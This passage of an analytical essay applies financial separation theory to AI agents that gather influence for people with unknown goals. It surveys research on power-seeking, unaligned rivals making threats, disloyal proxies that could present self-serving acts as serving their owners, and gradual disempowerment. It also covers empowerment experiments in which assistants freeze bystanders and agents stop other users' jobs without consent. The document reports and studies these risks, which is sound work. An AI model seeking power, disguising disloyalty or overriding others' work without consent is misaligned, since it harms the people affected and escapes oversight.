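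Chess players do have something like prices, since beginners learn that a rook is worth five pawns. But nobody will exchange five pawns for a rook during a game, so a player can have the higher total and still lose. These values are only a guide to what usually helps a player win, so they don't help someone who doesn't yet know whether they are playing ordinary chess or antichess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

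### Options that power alone can't rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) works out when one position is more useful than another to an agent with unknown goals. The paper is about whether AI systems will tend to seek power for themselves, but the mathematics applies equally to a proxy for people with unknown goals.

In this framework, an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, plus every slight variation on each. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximises its expected utility will always choose the first position, because it can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Extra money, energy or computing power may expand an agent's options in roughly this way, though Tarsney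 warns that this is an idealisation.

The earlier proof of separation used the same idea to rank plans by wealth. Without prices, each of two positions may offer something that the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that in that case, no ranking of all positions can guarantee that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one.

His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible futures. The first kind lets its holder rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets its holder raise the chance of one future to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at 8.3 per cent.

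| What the owner wants | Chance of a good future if they can rule one out | Chance of a good future if they can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible future (the other nine are good) | 100% | 92% |
| To reach the only good future | 11% | 25% |

An AI that doesn't know which of these owners it serves can't know which position to choose. Either would work if the owner could later exchange it for the other, but positions like these rarely have buyers.

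Some things are useful even without a market. Free information never takes away an option, because an agent can ignore it. An agent that survives also has more choices than one that doesn't. Tarsney also points out that nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would appeal to agents with almost any goal. An AI wouldn't need to know people's goals to see that controlling the world would help achieve them. But it would have to take that control from everyone else, and the people it served would then depend on it completely. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for that much control, seeking power is risky and can rule out things people may turn out to want, such as a quiet private life.

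### Advantages that people can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Five of them resemble failures of the theorem's conditions.

| Advantage of an unaligned rival | Condition of the theorem that fails |
|---|---|
| It doesn't have to keep fragile humans alive | The owner can buy back whatever the plan uses up |
| It can gain from threats | No one can change the terms on which others trade |
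| It doesn't mind risking extinction | The market prices the project's risks |
| It can easily combine its goals with those of its allies | The owners agree on what the proxy should maximise |
| It has no scruples about its methods | The owner can sell or undo whatever the plan produces |

People want to stay alive, and an AI that does whatever they want may need them alive to find out what that is. A rival that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems people rely on. No amount of influence would bring them back to life, so the AI needs to know how much safety they would give up for more influence. Christiano thinks storing people and reviving them later could work, though most would be very unhappy about it. The rival might also be vulnerable, because machines depend on complex infrastructure.

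A rival might find it easier to change people's minds than to kill them. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, anyone who can manipulate the owner can redirect the AI. Christiano suggests that people could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but many would refuse to live that way. The separation theorem doesn't cover this case, because it takes the owner's preferences as given.

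Even a tiny minority can gain by making threats. In Christiano's example, 99 per cent of agents want X and 1 per cent want Y, and the Y agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X agents can't copy this strategy. If they care only about their average share, they should give in when they think the threat is more than 49.5 per cent likely to be carried out, although giving in may invite more threats. In a market of price-takers, by contrast, someone with 1 per cent of the wealth can buy only 1 per cent of the goods. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment that Taylor's argument doesn't cover threats either, because it applies only to games in which one player's loss is another's gain.

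Suppose a strategy would increase its user's influence by a fifth but has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. A rival that doesn't care about extinction will use it. People can't insure themselves against extinction, so whether their AI should use it too depends on how they feel about the risk. Christiano doubted that recklessness matters much, because it is far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replied that some people want to end all life in order to end suffering, and could build an AI to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants an empty universe has an advantage.

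Several AIs with simple, explicit goals may be able to compromise and act as one. People who don't know what they want must instead agree on who will control whatever they gain together. Christiano suggests they could hold a lottery for control, divide the gains fairly and negotiate afterwards, or let a vote overrule certain uses. But even the lottery isn't neutral between preferences, because nobody with the logarithmic utility used earlier would stake everything on a 1-in-99 chance of winning what all 99 groups hold. Christiano's version reduces this risk by letting the groups bargain over the prize before they know who has won.

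The quickest way to gain influence may also involve lies, exploitation or, in Dai's example, large numbers of computer programs that suffer. Owners who object to this are like Hart and Zingales's shareholders, who can't always use a company's profits to repair the damage it has done, so their AI needs to know their objections before it acts. Christiano thinks strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. More generally, he notes that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it.

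### Will the AI work for its owners?

Christiano worries most that people may learn to build highly capable AIs before they learn to build ones that work for them. The separation theorem can't help with this, because it assumes a faithful manager.

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) study managers who have interests of their own. They define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both are trying to do well for themselves, the agent won't always act in the principal's best interests. The resulting agency cost is the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good behaviour, and the remaining loss from decisions that still aren't the best ones for the principal.

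In the 20√I example, an investment of 64 gives the owner a wealth of 164. If the manager prefers to invest only 25, because a small business is less work, the owner's wealth falls to 155. If the owner pays an auditor 3 and the manager responds by investing 49, wealth before the auditor's fee rises to 163. The agency cost is then the fee of 3 plus a remaining loss of 1, for a total of 4, compared with 9 without the auditor.

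The auditor can check whether a proxy is following the best plan without knowing what the owner wants, because market prices show which plan is worth most. Flexible influence has no market price, so it is harder both to find the best plan and to catch a proxy that isn't following it. An AI that served itself could describe almost anything it did as gathering influence for its owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI labour may be too fast, complex and large in scale for people to oversee.

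The flexibility that makes resources useful to people with unknown goals also makes them useful to a disloyal AI. Suppose an AI could gather either flexible resources worth 120 to its owners or specialised ones worth 100 that the AI can't use. If the chance that the AI would keep the flexible resources is more than one in six, the owners are better off on average with the specialised ones. The owners should therefore sometimes give a proxy a narrower task if they doubt its loyalty.

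### Will anyone enforce the owners' claims?

Even a faithful AI can fail people if nobody respects their right to what it has gathered. The theorem assumes that whoever owns a claim can collect on it. Jensen and Meckling note that this depends on the state, whose police and courts enforce contracts. New laws and court decisions can also change the parties' rights after they sign.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states respect their citizens' interests partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI did all of this, the state would have less reason to care what people wanted or to leave their property alone. The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. But even these states need human officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders, while a state with an automated army might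 not need them.

Suppose an asset pays 5 a year forever. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it is worth 100. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the state will seize it, the present value of its expected payments falls to 47.5. The owner may not be able to insure against this, because an insurance contract is also property, and a state that seizes the asset may refuse to enforce the contract. Adding more markets wouldn't remove the risk, since every market relies on the same enforcement.

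People could also keep all their property and still lose influence. Suppose they start with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth doubles while the total grows tenfold. They now have 19.8 per cent. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but if the price of land has risen as fast as total wealth, they can buy only a fifth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

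Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing out the revenue. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people more dependent on the state just as it came to need them less. They also suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. These delegates would be proxies in the sense used here and would face the same difficulties.

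None of this is certain to happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and armies still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

### What if people save less than their rivals?

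People care about many things besides the distant future. Suppose they hold 99 per cent of the world's resources but devote only a tenth of this to long-run influence, while an unaligned AI devotes all of its 1 per cent. The AI's share of the resources that shape the future is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1 \times 99} = \frac{1}{10.9} \approx 9.2\%.$$

The AI's share would be about 2 per cent if people set aside half of their resources, and about 50 per cent if they set aside only a hundredth.

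People who spend more than a rival AI will lose ground to it, even if their own AI invests just as well. A good proxy can't prevent this, because its owners still decide how much to save.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage for the AI. That is right if people set aside a tenth of their resources at the start and reinvest everything this fund earns, but not if they keep spending nine-tenths of their income. In that case, if both sides earn 5 per cent a year and the AI reinvests all of it, the AI will own half of everything after about 105 years.

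People who would rather enjoy their wealth now are getting what they prefer. But Dai worried that on reflection they might wish they had given the long run more weight, and by then much of the future's potential value could be lost. Christiano suggested that a majority could regain some of the lost influence by taxing savers. The tax would have to take about nine-tenths of the AI's savings to bring its share back down to 1 per cent.

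### Values that compete better than others

Carlsmith argues that good values could lose influence even if every AI faithfully served its owner. Rivals with different goals often gather resources in the same way. An AI whose goal is to create happy lives and one whose goal is to make paperclips could behave identically until they began to use their resources. He makes an exception for agents he calls locusts, which value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An AI serving people could keep up by doing the same, but it would have nothing left to give its owners.

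The two sides couldn't solve this by bargaining. In an ordinary arms race, each side would rather spend less on weapons, so both can gain from an agreement to limit them. A locust enjoys the race, so it doesn't have this reason to agree. Carlsmith concludes that people would have to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful. The degree of control this would take frightens him, since whoever had it could also use it to stop all change and experiment, but he thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of it.

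How much damage locusts could do depends partly on whether territory in space is easier to defend than to attack. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith concedes that he has picked the most awkward possible rival, and that real competition may never produce it. But he also sees gradual pressure in that direction, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may outcompete those that see it only as a means. An AI that spent decades gathering influence for others might also come to value power for its own sake.

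### Testing whether an AI serves all goals equally well

Even an AI that faithfully follows instructions may be much better at some tasks than at others. Christiano worries that AIs and institutions will be easier to build for goals that are easy to measure, and that these goals will then crowd out the rest. Evan Hubinger has proposed a test for this, in which developers would direct an AI towards many different goals and measure how well it pursued each one. The AI would pass if its scores varied little.

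To score the AI on a goal, the developers imagine ranking all possible actions by how well they serve that goal. They then repeatedly halve the list, keeping the better half each time. The score is the number of halvings needed before a random choice from the remaining actions would do as well as the AI. An AI scores 2 if it does as well as a random choice from the best quarter of actions, and 10 if it does as well as one from the best 1/1,024.

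Hubinger imagines the chief executive of Google using an AI that is much better at making money than at improving the world. The executive wants profits, but also for other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. He might give the AI wide powers to make money without realising that his other goals would suffer in the long run. Even if he did realise, competition from companies with similar systems might leave him little choice but to do it anyway.

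The test measures how evenly an AI serves different goals, not how useful it is. An AI that scored 12 for profit and 8 for the public good would do worse on the test than one that scored 5 for each, even though the first is better at both. An owner with no rivals might reasonably prefer the first AI. But if everyone used it, people who cared only about profit would gain an advantage over those who cared about the public good.

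In a complete market, the AI would only need to be good at making money, because its owners could use the money to buy whatever else they wanted. If they instead need the AI itself to turn influence into the things they want, being worse at achieving some goals acts like a trading cost. As with Plans X and Y earlier, a small cost needn't change the best plan. But if the AI wastes much of its owners' influence whenever they want something hard to measure, it needs to know in advance how likely they are to want it.

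## What experiments with AI agents show about serving unknown goals

Researchers have trained AI assistants in small environments, such as a grid of squares or a code editor, to widen a person's options without being told the person's goal. These experiments are the closest substitute for a decades-long trial of an AI that gathers influence for people who don't know what they want, which nobody can run. Most of them reward the assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions can change what happens next. Empowerment resembles flexible influence, but researchers can measure it.

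### How to measure a person's options

Suppose someone on a grid can step in four directions, each leading to a different square. They have four possible futures, and their empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of four, or 2 bits. If boxes block two directions, the person can reach two squares or stay put, and their empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If boxes block all four, their empowerment is zero.

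Counting isn't enough when chance also affects the outcome. Someone whom a gale blows to a random square has many possible futures but no control over them. The general definition, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), applied to helping people, is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(A)}\,\big[H(S) - H(S \mid A)\big].$$

Here A is the person's sequence of actions, S is the state of the world some steps later, and H measures uncertainty. The first term is how unsure an observer would be about S, and the second is how unsure they would remain after learning what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. In the gale the two terms are equal, so empowerment is zero.

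Calculating a person's empowerment exactly is slow in anything much larger than a grid, so researchers estimate it by simulating random sequences of actions and counting the distinct results or measuring how spread out they are. The assistant learns by trial and error to earn more reward, and part of its reward is this estimate.

Wealth and empowerment both measure options, but wealth weights each option by its price, while empowerment counts all distinct outcomes equally. An assistant that maximizes empowerment might therefore open a door to three empty storerooms instead of a door to a hospital. In a complete market, the owner could trade access to the storerooms for whatever they needed. The owner can't make that trade in the grid experiments, so they test what happens when the theorem's sixth condition, that later trade can serve the owner's wants, holds only in part.

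### Clearing a path to an unknown destination

In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person headed for a goal on a grid, and an assistant could move boxes that were too heavy for the person. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which boxes surrounded the person at the centre. Some assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
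|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistants failed when they moved a box onto the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, and both stayed stuck until time ran out. The empowering assistant avoided this problem, but the person took two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal. A proxy's ignorance doesn't hurt the owner in Fisher's setting, but here it slowed the person down, and a short, reliable list of possible goals was useful.

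Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also earned a reward for empowerment. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft, which helps wherever the player wants to land.

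When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered to keep every landing site within reach and wouldn't let the player land. A proxy who reinvested all of an owner's money and never let them spend any would make the same mistake. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the owner can spend their wealth whenever they like.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) asked when more empowerment helps people get what they want. It measured effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves instead of on the most control they could have. Over a long enough horizon, it proved that

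$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where J is the average reward people achieve across all possible goals, β is how reliably they choose actions that serve their goals, and e is about 2.718. Raising empowerment therefore raises a floor under the average reward.

This is a weaker guarantee than Fisher's, which covers every owner separately. An assistant could raise the average while leaving someone with an unusual goal worse off. The proof also assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, but real people's goals cluster. The paper gives the example of a couple who want a child. Having one would reduce their choice of holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to prevent it.

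The same paper tested its method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In three kitchens, the cook and the assistant together scored 21 to 40 per cent more than the cook and an assistant that moved at random. Du and colleagues' older method did no better than random movement in any of them. The newer method can therefore handle a more complicated world, but every cook wanted to make and serve dishes, so we can learn little from the game about people whose goals differ.

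### An assistant that leaves decisions to the user

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Its method, Empower, relies on the fact that typing predictable text gives a person little control. If the assistant types that text, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice matters.

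The training data were attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The researchers cut each program at a random point, and a language model estimated how likely each length of continuation was. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation that stayed above a chosen probability, about 80 per cent in the simulated tests, and then stop. Nobody had to rate the suggestions, and the model that estimated the probabilities was never given the problem the programmer was trying to solve.

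Ellis and colleagues tested three small assistants on 554 competition problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. The pairs solved 17.0 to 17.8 per cent of the problems with Empower and 7.0 to 10.1 per cent with the best alternative for each assistant. With a different simulated programmer, the figures were 21.8 to 28.2 per cent for Empower and 17.0 to 19.8 per cent for the alternatives, so the size of the gain depends heavily on who is being helped.

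Eighteen people also tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model that made suggestions of limited length. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. Empower made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333) and shorter ones (44 characters, compared with 82). People accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

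This division of labour resembles separation, because the assistant does what almost any user would want done and leaves the rest to the user. But everyone who worked on a given problem was trying to pass the same tests, so the study shows that an assistant can help without being told the goal, but not that it helps people with different goals equally well. A programmer with unusual aims might get less from it, because the assistant completes only what a model can predict.

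### When helping one person costs another

The experiments so far involved one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help. They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid and varied what the assistant could do. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

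| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage the bystander needed. Those that could freeze the bystander often did so when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so an assistant using it has less reason to stop them.

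In other layouts, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, so this counts as disempowerment in the comparison even though the assistant took nothing away.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no clear effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. A manager balancing shareholders' interests can weight them by their shares, but there is no obvious equivalent for a user and a bystander.

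These results bear on the conditions that owners are price-takers and agree on what the proxy should maximise. In a market of price-takers, a user who wanted the passage would have to pay a price that reflected its value to the bystander, but on the grid the assistant takes it without paying. The percentages apply only to tiny grids with a bystander who never adapts, but the experiments show that an assistant can do harm without being hostile or even knowing the bystander's goal.

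*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a theory of how an AI could preserve people's power by considering the goals they might have, without learning which ones they do have. The AI would still need a model of how people with each possible goal would behave. Fisher's manager doesn't need such a model, because prices already summarise what other people will do.

### When everyone has their own agent

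Consumer agents already make purchases through users' accounts, and several people's agents can add items to a single DoorDash order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each person had their own agent and all the agents drew on one resource. The agents could message one another. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that received everyone's requests. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models tested.

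| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of the code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

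In a fourth test, agents placed group food orders or booked lodging. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents knew what their own users wanted, so unknown goals didn't cause these failures. Each agent lacked a reliable way to weigh its user's request against everyone else's. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that AI models process) from a budget of 100 million. Because the tokens had no price, an agent had to find out whose jobs mattered more. A price would let an agent withdraw a job that wasn't worth the cost, without knowing anything about the other researchers.

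As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models more often interfered with other people's jobs, stopping or shrinking them without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high total score can hide poor treatment of individual job owners.

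Paliskara and colleagues found ways to reduce the losses. On the computing budget, adding a team leader with instructions to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In the clinic, instructions that included booking urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 per cent, also above the coordinator. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading a message about the special request. When agents had to read all waiting messages first, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45 per cent when the runs were repeated without that change.

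The teams did worse in all four settings, which is good evidence that agents who can each serve one person may serve a group badly. The size of the gap is less likely to generalize, because the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts and a few instructions could reverse the result. But outside a laboratory, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a leader or set the rules.

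### Do AI advisers follow the client's tastes?

The theorem's conditions come closest to holding for money, and several studies have tested language models as investment advisers. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four GPT models to build portfolios from the same 20 products for 1,000 invented clients. They varied age, income, savings and other traits almost independently, then worked out which traits best predicted the advice. In most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon mattered much less, and income hardly at all. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the traits more evenly.

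Responding to risk tolerance doesn't violate separation here, because the theorem leaves the choice between shares and bonds to the owner. But ignoring the client's other circumstances is a mistake, because the builder and the bankruptcy lawyer from the repair-shop example should hold different securities even if they have the same risk tolerance.

When clients don't state their preferences, models fall back on their own defaults. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three older models an investor questionnaire 100 times each. Without further instructions, GPT-4o answered as a moderately aggressive investor, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 were more cautious. All three answered as long-term investors. They scored about 10 for risk tolerance when told to answer as a risk-averse person, and 34 to 39 when told to answer as a risk-seeking person.

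Telling a model to adopt one preference sometimes changed another. Gemini chose a much shorter investment horizon when told to be risk-seeking than when told to be risk-averse, and GPT-4o did the opposite. An adviser that mixes up risk tolerance and patience in this way could give a client the wrong plan even after asking the right question.

Models also respond to what clients say about their situation. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), models recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower when prompts mentioned financial hardship, and about 4 points higher when prompts mentioned the wider economy. When prompts mentioned risk preferences, the recommended saving rate barely changed, but the recommended share of equities was 2.1 points lower. These adjustments are sensible, since saving is also up to the owner. The results don't show whether people follow the advice or benefit from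 it.

In a perfect market, a proxy should discount at the market rate, however impatient the owner is. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between a smaller sum sooner and 20 cents in four weeks. Asked to explain its answer, the model said it had estimated a discount rate that people commonly show in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence of how it reached an answer, but if this one is right, the model used a typical person's discount rate instead of the user's own or the market's.

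*EconEvals* (2025) includes a more systematic test, in which a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. In one version, the model has to find its own basis for choosing. In another, it must apply the user's preferred annual interest rate. At a continuously compounded rate of 5 per cent, for example, it should choose any sum above $105.13 in a year over $100 now.

A model should discount at the user's own rate only if the user can't borrow. Suppose the user asks it to discount at 20 per cent a year, the market rate is 5 per cent, and the choice is between $100 now and $110 in a year. A model that obeyed would take the $100. But the user could borrow $104.76 today against the later payment, so the model would leave the user worse off even though it followed the user's preferences.

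*LiveMACE* (2026) tests trading agents in live markets. It separates a client's strict rules from softer preferences, such as keeping 5 to 15 per cent of the account in cash and favouring certain cryptocurrencies. It is a useful test of whether agents obey a client, but to test Fisher separation it would also have to distinguish preferences that should change an investment from those the client could satisfy by trading afterwards.

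Even an agent that draws this distinction correctly needs to be good at business. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), 11 language models ran the finances of a simulated company. The company survived to the end in only 16 per cent of their runs, and 5 of the models never kept it going that long. Two human experts both did, and scored nearly twice as high as the best model. Newer models may do better. The result is about competence, which the theorem takes for granted, and doesn't bear on any of the six conditions.

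### How to test for separation directly

A direct test would change only the owner's tastes and check whether the agent still chose the same investment. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest is an exercise in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), where a model chooses between two equally risky projects, one with a higher NPV. Risk aversion is irrelevant to this choice, but when the researchers steered the model, its internal activity shifted from concepts such as capital budgeting towards hedging. That suggests a possible source of error, but it concerns the model's own attitude to risk, not an owner's. Because the projects are equally risky, the exercise also doesn't test whether the model accounts for what a market for risk makes possible.

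The 20√I example could be used for a fuller test. The agent would receive 100 to invest for an owner, and would be told how patient the owner is and on what terms the owner can borrow and lend. It would choose the investment and the loan separately. In half of the runs the owner could borrow and lend freely at 25 per cent, and in the other half not at all. The predictions for three kinds of agent show why both halves are necessary.

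| Agent | Invests with a market (patient / impatient owner) | Invests with no market (patient / impatient owner) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the owner's tastes | 64 / 64 | 64 / 64 |
| Always follows the owner's tastes | 66.7 / 11.1 | 66.7 / 11.1 |
| Uses separation only when it holds | 64 / 64 | 66.7 / 11.1 |

With a market, the first agent would look perfect even if it had never read the description of the owner. The second would seem attentive but would cost the impatient owner 13 per cent of their wealth. The loans are a further check, since with a market the third agent should lend a little for the patient owner and borrow heavily for the impatient one.

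An experiment could use the repair shop to test attitudes to risk in the same way. If the shop costs 60 to set up, the agent's decision should depend on the owner's attitude to risk when only the bond trades, but not when the share trades too.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the test would need many runs, including some that change only an irrelevant detail, such as the owner's name. Suppose the amount an agent invests for the same owner has a standard deviation of 6. Reliably detecting an average difference of 3 between two owners would then take about 63 runs for each. The researchers should also decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, since a test with too few runs could miss a real difference.

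The wording of the test also matters, because a model trained on finance textbooks may recognise the phrase "net present value" and recite the rule. A harder version would leave out such phrases and reveal the state of the market only through ordinary details, such as a bank's letter refusing the owner a loan. To pass it, an agent would have to know the theorem, as in the easier version, and also notice when the theorem stops applying.
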